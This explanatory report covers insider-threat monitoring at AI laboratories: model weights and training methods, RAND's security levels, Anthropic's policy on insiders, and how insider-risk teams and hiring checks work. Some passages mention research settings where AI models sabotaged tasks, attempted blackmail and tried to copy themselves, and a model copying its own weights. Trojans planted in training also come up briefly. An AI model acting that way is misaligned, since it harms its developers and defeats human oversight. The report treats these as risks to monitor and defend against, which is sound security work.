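# Insider threat monitoring and 24/7 security operations at AI laboratories

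## What an AI laboratory has to protect, and from whom

An AI laboratory is a company, or part of one, that trains advanced AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company ByteDance all run one. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to a laboratory's systems or premises, and some rules now count AI models as insiders too. Insider threat monitoring means noticing when insiders use that access to steal, damage, leak or misuse what the laboratory holds. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches a company's computer systems for attacks, often at all hours, and starts the response when it finds one.

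Insider threat monitoring and security operations are closely related. Both depend on the same logs, and an outsider who has stolen an employee's password at first looks just like the employee.

### What is worth taking

Much of an AI laboratory's spending goes into producing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, puts weights ahead of everything else because they already contain the computing, data and research that went into training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs but still needs computing to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its network, but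 may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the laboratory's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. By 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps defenders because a transfer that large is easier to notice than an emailed document.

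Algorithmic insights have no such protection. These are the methods and know-how for designing the network, cleaning the data, training efficiently and running the finished model cheaply. Someone can carry them out in a document or in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up that drew on 20 experts, reports no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

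Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who had obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a model, but could have used it to make each of its own models more useful.

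Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold each year. If a rival two years behind on methods stole everything it lacked, it could therefore match a result with about a ninth of the computing it would otherwise need. A real theft would bring less, because nobody steals everything and the rival would still need the engineers, data and computing to use what it took.

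Losing the weights of an unreleased model harms the laboratory more than losing those of a model it already sells. The thief may get the model before the laboratory has finished testing what it can do. Some internal versions also lack the usual safeguards, so a thief would not need to remove them. One example is a "helpful-only" version, which developers keep for evaluation and which does not refuse dangerous requests. Even without a copy, a competitor could plan better by knowing that a model exists and roughly how good it is.

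User data and business plans are more ordinary secrets. User data includes the conversations and files that people share with a chatbot. Its loss harms those people first, and then creates legal duties for the laboratory. Business plans, such as prices, launch dates and chip orders, can be very valuable to a competitor or a trader, but they go out of date, often within months. Any large software company has similar secrets to protect, and mostly the same tools work for a laboratory.

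### Theft, sabotage, leaks and misuse

Theft usually involves exfiltration, moving data out of a protected system without permission. The public accusations so far look fairly ordinary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, mentions former Tesla engineers accused in 2019 of taking driver-assistance code to a new job at a Chinese company, and a lawsuit in which Yahoo accuses an engineer of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. Both accusations concern code, which is far smaller than a frontier model's weights.

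Sabotage damages an asset without removing it. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, accused an intern, a doctoral student, of tampering with code in a model-training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

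How much harm the intern did is in dispute. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024), in Fortune, gave a headline figure of $10 million. *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, from Digital Watch, reported that the company dismissed rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors. ByteDance said the tampering disrupted one research project in its commercial technology team and did not affect official projects. A company has reasons to understate such damage in public and overstate it in court, so neither the $10 million figure nor the $1.1 million claim is strong evidence of the harm done. The dates are more useful to a security team because, if ByteDance has them right, an intern was able to alter training code in two successive months before losing the job.

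In that case, training tasks visibly went wrong. A backdoor, or trojan, is a form of sabotage that is harder to notice. It is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model by altering its training data or weights. It has no visible effect in ordinary tests but changes the model's behaviour when a chosen trigger appears. After several years of work on finding and removing trojans, Reese and colleagues concluded that removing one without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Because a laboratory cannot simply inspect the finished model and clear it, records of who changed the training data and code are more valuable.

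A leak discloses information to people who are not authorized to have it, such as reporters or the public. American security officials use the word only for deliberate disclosure to the media and call an accidental disclosure a spill. Leaks are awkward to police because some contain warnings of danger that outsiders have good reason to hear.

The fourth harm is misuse of internal models, which an employee can do without taking anything. They might ask an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, to help break into another company's network. Software that monitors large file transfers would not detect this, and any evidence would be in the record of what the employee asked and what the model did.

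### Who counts as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two elements of US government definitions of insider threat as authorised access and an action that does damage. Harm counts whether the insider causes it "wittingly or unwittingly". A programme designed to catch only malicious insiders will miss a large share of the ways secrets get out.

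Malicious insiders act for personal reasons, such as money, conviction or a grievance. By ByteDance's account, the intern was one of them. Other insiders act for someone else, perhaps a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that has paid them or threatened their family. A background check at hiring would find nothing if the person was honest then and an outsider recruited or coerced them three years later. Such insiders can also go undetected for decades, as did Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official cited by Pistillo and colleagues who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state.

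Careless insiders mean no harm, but they describe their work too freely at a conference or to a friend at another laboratory. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the human routes to algorithmic insights, including the defender's weak habits and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. This rating is a judgement, not a count of incidents, but it is plausible because people can reveal algorithmic insights in a conversation at a bar, which software on a laptop cannot detect.

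Someone who obtains a job under a false identity, by contrast, is hostile before the first day of work. This person gets in through the hiring process and from then on uses access that the laboratory has granted.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the definition of insider threats aimed most directly at AI developers. It covers "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources in the organisation, as well as "accidental model leakage". The examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*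 (2025), a European Commission web page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The part of the European definition that covers accidents mentions only models, so it seems to exclude a researcher who innocently gives away a training method over dinner. The American definitions cover carelessness, but Pistillo and colleagues found that most of them refer to "a person" or to personnel, which leaves out AI models.

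It is debatable whether a model belongs in the same category as a spy, but there is a practical reason to include it. Laboratories give AI agents accounts, permissions and access to code, much as they do new employees. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, concede that such behaviour in artificial tests does not show that models will do the same at work, though they also cite occasional anomalies outside research settings. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the lessons of personnel security to AI, argues that conventional cyber security cannot by itself solve the problem of AI insiders. It also likens the amount of AI safety and security research that technology companies fund or conduct to tobacco firms' past sponsorship of most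 research on smoking. That is a fair reason to compare laboratories' accounts of their own defences with other evidence.

An intruder with stolen credentials is not an insider under any of these definitions, but the two are hard to tell apart by their computer activity. Most access systems check whether a username, a password and perhaps a code from a phone are valid, and whether the account has permission to open the file. An intruder who has captured all of these passes every check. The remaining evidence is behaviour, such as connecting from an unfamiliar machine or searching through folders that the real employee knows well or never opens. An insider who has decided to steal may also start opening unusual folders, so that signal can point to either. One measure in the Code of Practice covers "insider threats or compromised accounts" together and prescribes the same remedy for both, limiting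 how many people have direct access to the weights.

### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention makes the harmful act impossible or difficult. The Code's measures include background checks, encryption of stored weights, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments that keep a model from reaching other systems. Prevention is limited in a research organisation because people have to work with the things they might steal. But RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a laboratory can let staff query and study a model through an interface that resists copying.

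Detection begins with logs, which are automatic records of who did what on a system and when. Software searches the logs and raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern or departs from the usual. Many alerts are false positives, set off by harmless activity such as a researcher copying a huge file at midnight to meet a deadline the next morning. Once an alert looks real, the response may include locking an account, disconnecting a machine from the network, preserving evidence or calling a lawyer. The right mix of detection and response depends on which attackers the laboratory means to stop. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defences by the strength of the attacker they could withstand.

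US government agencies had formal insider-threat programmes years before AI laboratories made public promises about them. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments on AI, which the law firm Jones Day described as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). One was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*, which covers a second group of companies, contains the same promise. Companies were to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people who need it for their jobs, and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

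An early OpenAI advertisement for an "Insider Risk Investigator" described the post as part of that commitment to the White House. The advertisement shows what OpenAI wanted to build, but is little evidence of how well it worked. Its list of duties is still a good outline of the job. The investigator would combine data from several sources to find possible threats, write the indicators that mark behaviour as suspicious, and look into individual cases with the legal and human resources departments. The investigator would also train colleagues and oversee data loss prevention, the software that detects or blocks sensitive data leaving by email, upload or copying.

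Those duties show how an insider-risk team differs from a SOC. Suppose an engineer's account downloads a large block of research code at three in the morning from a laptop it has never used before. The SOC analyst on shift wants to know whether the engineer or an intruder is using the account, and can lock it within minutes if the answer is unclear. If it was an intruder, the SOC goes on to find out how the password leaked and what else the intruder touched. If it was the engineer, most of the technical work is done, but finding out why the engineer downloaded the code takes longer. The engineer may have bought a new laptop and be working late, or may have accepted a job at a competitor the previous week. Finding out takes personnel records, legal advice and probably an interview, and a wrong accusation could ruin an innocent person's career. The insider-risk team therefore keeps its cases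 to a small circle, which can exclude the SOC analysts who raised the alert, because they are insiders too and can see more of the company's systems than most employees.

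## Deciding which attackers the defences must stop

Whether a laboratory's security is good enough depends on who is attacking it. Measures that defeat a lone hacker may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, and may do nothing to stop a researcher who already has a password. A security team must therefore name the strongest attacker it means to stop before it chooses its defences. If it doesn't name one, outsiders cannot test a promise of "strong security" or show that the laboratory broke it.

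### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND built its 2024 scheme around this choice. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and two insider-threat specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring a thief closer to the model weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or attacking outdated software. Others use people, by bribing or threatening an employee or planting a job candidate. The list also includes armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these techniques, though not necessarily against an AI company.

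The experts also judged who could use each technique. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their people, time and money:

- OC1: one person with some professional skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2: one broadly capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. This class also includes insiders.
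- OC4: about 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state, such as legal cover and intercepted communications.
- OC5: about 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge.

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

An insider has much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but starts with access. RAND put both in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping can mislead because it fits a disgruntled engineer acting alone, but not one working for a foreign intelligence service with that service's training, money and tools. A laboratory that fears recruitment by a state therefore has to look at defences built for OC4 or OC5.

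### What each security level requires

The security levels match the attackers, so SL3 should thwart OC3. RAND generally placed a measure in the lowest level whose attacker could use the technique that the measure blocks. Each level also includes everything below it. These are the main requirements that bear on insiders:

| Level | Insider programme | Monitoring | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Security training for new staff; no more access than each role needs | A log of which account opened the weights, and when | Internal review at least once a year |
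| SL2 | Regular training; mock phishing to find staff who ignore the rules | Records of all sensitive actions, in a store that nobody can edit | Review and attack tests by an outside firm; rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Background checks for all staff; extensive screening every six months for those who can reach weights or sensitive systems | Manual checks of sampled activity; software that looks for anomalies; decoy files | An elite outside team with employee credentials and access to the code; attempts to enter the offices |
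| SL4 | A programme matching US rules for classified data; stricter reliability checks for people with direct access to weights | Logs that hardware protects from editing; an alert for any activity outside a short list of understood uses | A team with experience against foreign intelligence services; attempts to get data out from inside the weight store |
| SL5 | Supervised physical access for everyone; protection for executives and staff with sensitive material | Routine, rigorous inspection of devices | A continuing search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

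For insider threat monitoring, the largest step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of the attackers that SL2 must stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds a formal insider-threat programme and a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, so a company of 2,000 would need a team of 100. The programme includes training staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of the cases other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

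State attackers are likely to hold many "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. RAND therefore calls for independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and thought a laboratory would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

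RAND offers the levels as a benchmark, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a laboratory could meet SL3 and still be open to the kind of tampering that ByteDance alleged against its intern. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. For example, elaborate network monitoring is little help if someone has left an unprotected copy of the weights on another server.

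### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. They kept the five classes of attacker and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Their list has 44 attack vectors, six of them new and specific to insights. These include former employees taking knowledge with them, people drawing a secret out of a researcher in conversation, and strangers reading a laptop screen over someone's shoulder.

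A glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal a training method, but it is at best one step towards stealing weights. A laboratory can keep weights exclusively on servers, as RAND requires from SL2 upwards, so that they cannot be stolen from laptops. It cannot do this with a method that dozens of people need for their daily work. Guarding the code does not protect the copies of the method in documents and people's memories. Egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a system, are also of little use when the secret fits in a paragraph.

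Insights vary, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest looking at how complex each one is, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A useful prompt format may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A laboratory that thinks attackers are more likely to want its weights than its insights might reasonably aim for level 4 for the weights and only level 2 for the insights.

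The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information their work requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces named compartments with lists of authorised people. It also adds new-hire screening, spot checks on staff and behaviour analytics (software that flags people who act differently from their peers or their own past). ISL4 separates compartments cryptographically, so that a planted employee could reach only one area of research. It also adds rules about private life, such as requiring staff to report relationships and restricting their foreign travel. Mandatory holidays help to expose irregularities that an employee can hide only while present. At ISL5 nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected insights takes place at approved sites, and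 some staff may have to live there.

This is a serious drawback for a research organisation, because many discoveries come from combining ideas that such a system would keep apart. The experts disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified this burden. Those who wanted the strictest measures mostly accepted that the burden would be very heavy, and those who stressed it did not generally deny the need for security. Specialists from conventional cyber security also doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, which those from the intelligence world mostly thought essential for defending against states.

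Laboratories' own AI tools can also weaken the divisions between teams. A coding assistant with broad access to the company's files may reveal one team's work to someone on another team who doesn't have permission to see it.

The experts thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A laboratory that has not dealt with these weaknesses has little reason to begin with measures such as soundproofing.

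### How Anthropic narrowed its insider target

Anthropic introduced its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), in 2023, before RAND's report. ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse, but they do not cover the same attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the ASL-3 security standard to stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not add much to the harm the excluded attackers could already do.

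Anthropic changed a footnote in the version of its policy that took effect on 14 May 2025, and described the change as a minor revision. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard, the same month (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

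In this policy, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone with standing access to systems that process model weights or the right to request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who can request access is sophisticated, while a trained spy in the marketing department would count as basic if no state were involved. The standard covered basic insiders, who would first have to break into the relevant systems, but not sophisticated insiders, who are best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, must defend against a senior member of the research team.

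There are reasons to exclude people who need access for their work. Stopping them is expensive, and a state that can recruit an employee probably has weapons experts already. But an employee with access could sell or publish the weights without a state's help. The exclusion also weakens the promise to stop outsiders, because a criminal using such an employee's stolen password looks much like a dishonest insider.

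In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included an insider-threat programme, simulated insider attacks, and a rule that access to weights be temporary and require a colleague's approval. A laboratory can have all these controls and still decline to promise that they will stop a determined person with access.

### Was Anthropic meeting its own standard?

In late 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of this standard. The policy said the defences must stop corporate espionage teams, and the critic's argument concerned these attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's Claude models, and the critic inferred from the regions where customers can use the models that many ordinary data centres hold copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's staff would have almost unlimited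 physical access to the machines. The critic argued that a competent team could then extract the weights while the model was running. Anthropic had itself published a paper on protections that would make this much harder, but most of them were not yet standard practice.

The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of around 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the critic objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, without an exception for those with little motive.

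Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models, including in the cloud, without exception. The officer would not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee argued that the May revision had put the whole scenario out of scope, because people with access at a cloud provider are insiders too. The employee later said they had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead.

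Another reply challenged the technical step, on the grounds that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read the data on it. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers have a long record of defeating hardware they can handle freely.

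None of this established that anyone could have taken the weights, and whether physical access could yield a usable copy remained a matter of opinion. The objection to the wording is stronger, because Anthropic had promised to stop cloud staff if they counted as outsiders, but had excluded those with the most access from that promise if they counted as insiders. The critic thought a definition based on access to systems might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, where readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, but the footnote described a broader group. A laboratory can avoid this argument by stating whether its cloud providers' employees count as insiders and which kind of access matters.

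### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a company that paused for safety might fall behind less careful rivals.

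The treatment of insiders differs sharply between the two. RAND's SL3 is included for comparison.

| Commitment or benchmark | Insiders covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard before 14 May 2025 | Insiders other than highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Company requirement |
| ASL-3 standard from 14 May 2025 | Employees who neither have nor can request access to systems that process weights, unless compromised by a state | Company requirement |
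| Anthropic's plan for automated research, July 2026 | Human insiders and AI systems, through logs of all critical development work | Company plan |
| Anthropic's industry recommendation for automated research, July 2026 | All employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers | Recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| RAND's SL3 | Insiders with significant access but limited resources, including senior researchers | Voluntary benchmark |

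The rows on automated research concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. For this stage Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would gather logs of every critical development activity in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This commits Anthropic to looking for misconduct by insiders, which is easier than stopping it.

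The matching recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument must cover misuse of internal tools and unauthorised changes to models, which RAND's levels for weights are not designed to measure. Against theft, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It recommends the same level for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

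Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of such weapons, so the dispute over what those protections cover still matters. Anthropic also promises to publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks, including the security measures in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the security of model weights among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models, so Anthropic now treats a model as a possible source of theft as well as a target.

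### What the rules require

European and American rules largely let a laboratory choose which attackers to defend against, but require it to put that choice in writing. Under the European Code of Practice, a signatory must define a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop, and these must include insiders. The European Commission can then hold the company to that goal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not prescribe a security level. Anthropic addresses such legal duties in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy does not cover all of its legal obligations to regulators.

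Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. These deadlines may not apply to every theft. In California, unauthorised access to weights or their removal counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied an entire unreleased model and nobody was killed or injured, the laboratory might have no duty under that provision to tell the state.

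## Setting up an insider-risk team and screening staff

Once a laboratory has decided which insiders it wants to stop, it needs staff to look for them. AI companies were slow to do this. The Washington Times (2024) called the defences against espionage at some leading laboratories "pitiful", drawing on research by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

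### Who belongs on the team

Two American guides set out the standard approach: the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) from the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University. Both call for a formal programme with senior backing and members from several departments, because the signs of trouble rarely turn up in one place. For example, the personnel department knows that an engineer has resigned, badge records show a Sunday visit to the office, and computer logs show a large download, but each fact looks innocent on its own.

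Investigators, detection engineers and intelligence analysts do most of the daily work. Investigators take a case from the first suspicion to a finding. Detection engineers write the rules that flag suspicious activity in the logs, and analysts study who might be trying to recruit or pressure the staff. The team also needs a lawyer, a personnel manager and someone from physical security. These three can have other jobs, but the team should choose them in advance so that nobody has to decide during a case who may hear about it.

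An AI laboratory has to adapt some of this advice. CERT starts with a list of critical assets, and a laboratory's list must include training methods that exist partly in people's heads. The team therefore needs someone who understands model training well enough to judge whether a researcher had a reason to open a particular file. AI agents have accounts but no personnel records, so each agent needs a named employee responsible for it. Some traditional warning signs may be less useful. Debt or a missed promotion may be a poor indicator of risk in a researcher whose shares are worth millions, and close friendships with staff at rival laboratories are too common in this field to be a warning by themselves.

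### What the laboratories advertise for

The laboratories' job advertisements show a similar division of work. OpenAI advertised for an *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* with five years' experience and practical knowledge of behaviour analytics and of SIEM (security information and event management) software, which gathers logs in one place and searches them for signs of attack. It also advertised for an *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, an intelligence analyst who would search social media and public records for signs that foreign governments were involved in stealing technology, and run checks on individuals and organisations. Both posts are undated and have since closed.

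By November 2026 OpenAI was advertising for a senior Global Security Investigator with at least eight years' experience to work on cases that last for months and may involve employees, outside attackers or suppliers. Another OpenAI role, *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, covers investigations involving unreleased hardware, with shipping and purchasing records as evidence. It pays $288,000 to $425,000 a year plus shares.

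Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about AI laboratories hiring specialists to catch insiders, reports that OpenAI's early-2024 advertisement for an insider-risk investigator asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. The newer posts are more senior, so comparing their salaries with that offer does not show how much pay for the same job has risen. The scope of the work is better evidence of change, because it centred on computer activity and data in 2024 and now also covers buildings, vendors and factories. This expansion would make sense even without new technology to protect, since a recorder hidden in a meeting room may leave no trace in computer logs.

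According to Huxiu, Anthropic divides the work between two posts. A threat-intelligence engineer tracks state and criminal hacking groups and turns the findings into detection rules. An insider-risk investigator handles alerts, runs full investigations and holds "sensitive interviews" with employees. The investigator also has to look for outsiders targeting staff, and to use Anthropic's Claude models to speed up the work.

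Job advertisements are weak evidence of a company's current staffing, though they show which roles it wants to fill. Epoch AI, a research group that has studied the laboratories' careers pages, points out that one listing may lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

Counts of people hired are somewhat better. Reuters published the most widely repeated figures on 12 November 2026, using data from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives them as follows:

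| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to about mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

These figures cover people hired into counterintelligence roles, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. They are not team sizes, because they leave out departures and an outside tracker has to decide which jobs qualify. The autumn's scandals probably explain little of the increase, since most of the year's recruiting was presumably over or under way when they became public. OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and the affair at the chipmaker Nvidia came to light in November.

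The Financial Times reported on 24 November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

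Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people, which few corporate investigators have seen first-hand. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand for them exceeded supply. But a company cannot obtain warrants, has no government files on its staff, and must follow employment law. The lawyer and the personnel manager therefore need the authority to stop an investigator who oversteps these limits.

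The team's written remit should also specify whom it may monitor. The American Prospect reported in September 2026, based on job postings and interviews with senior Anthropic security officials, that the company was building a system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI and was trying to predict incidents. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Protecting executives from violence is legitimate, but it can use the same analysts and search tools as insider-risk work. Without a written limit, a team set up to find thieves can end up monitoring the company's critics, some of whom may have friends on the staff.

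### How to examine someone who outranks the team

Chief executives and senior researchers can reach the most valuable secrets, and they are the people an insider-risk team will find hardest to question. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's board investigated and, Ma reports, did not think company secrets had been compromised. It reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR. A security officer with doubts about the relationship would have had to raise them with the most powerful person in the company or go around him.

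Security staff usually lose such arguments. A recruiter of security executives told Huxiu that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. A former security chief at ASML, the maker of chip-printing machines, estimated from personal impression that 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of spies reaching executives. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends training executives to recognise manipulation and giving other people a way to intervene when the boss will not listen.

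The insider-risk team needs a way to act on concerns about senior leaders without going through them. For ordinary cases, the team can report to the head of security or the general counsel. Reporting to the general counsel gives it quicker legal advice and some distance from the system administrators, whom it may have to investigate. Any concern about an executive, the head of security or the general counsel should go directly to a committee of independent directors, which can hire an outside law firm to run the inquiry. The executive under investigation should not be able to read the case file, and nobody should be able to cut the team's budget or dismiss its leader during a case without the committee's consent. Executives' accounts and devices must produce the same logs as everyone else's, because the committee will have nothing to examine if they are exempted for convenience.

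The committee's independence depends on who can remove its members. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A committee of directors elected by the trust could therefore examine the chief executive, who is a co-founder, without owing its seats to the founders. At a company whose founders control every board seat, an outside law firm gives weaker protection because it reports to people whom the founders can replace.

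### Checks before the first day

Screening begins with verifying the applicant's identity. Constantin quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. The warning appeared in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission shortly before Anthropic's listing in November. Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and most are hypothetical. Anthropic reports that this one has already occurred, but doesn't say how many such applicants there were or whether any were hired.

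In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, said it had mistakenly hired a North Korean worker. The applicant used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and passed four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 caught the new employee only because the company laptop began loading malicious software soon after it arrived.

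Generative AI makes hiring fraud easier. TechRadar reported in July 2026 that the technology can forge documents, write applications and supply answers during a live interview, so a small group can pose as many candidates. TechRadar also reported that behaviour analytics may miss an impostor, because someone who was hostile from the first day has no honest period to compare with. Comparing staff with colleagues in the same job still helps, as does keeping new employees away from the most sensitive systems for their first few months.

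To guard against stolen identities, the laboratory can require one meeting in person before it grants any access. At the meeting, it can compare the applicant's face with the identity document and with recordings of the interviews, and hand over the laptop instead of posting it. It should find referees' telephone numbers independently and not use those on the application. Anthropic tells American applicants that it may be unable to employ them if they withhold certain personal information.

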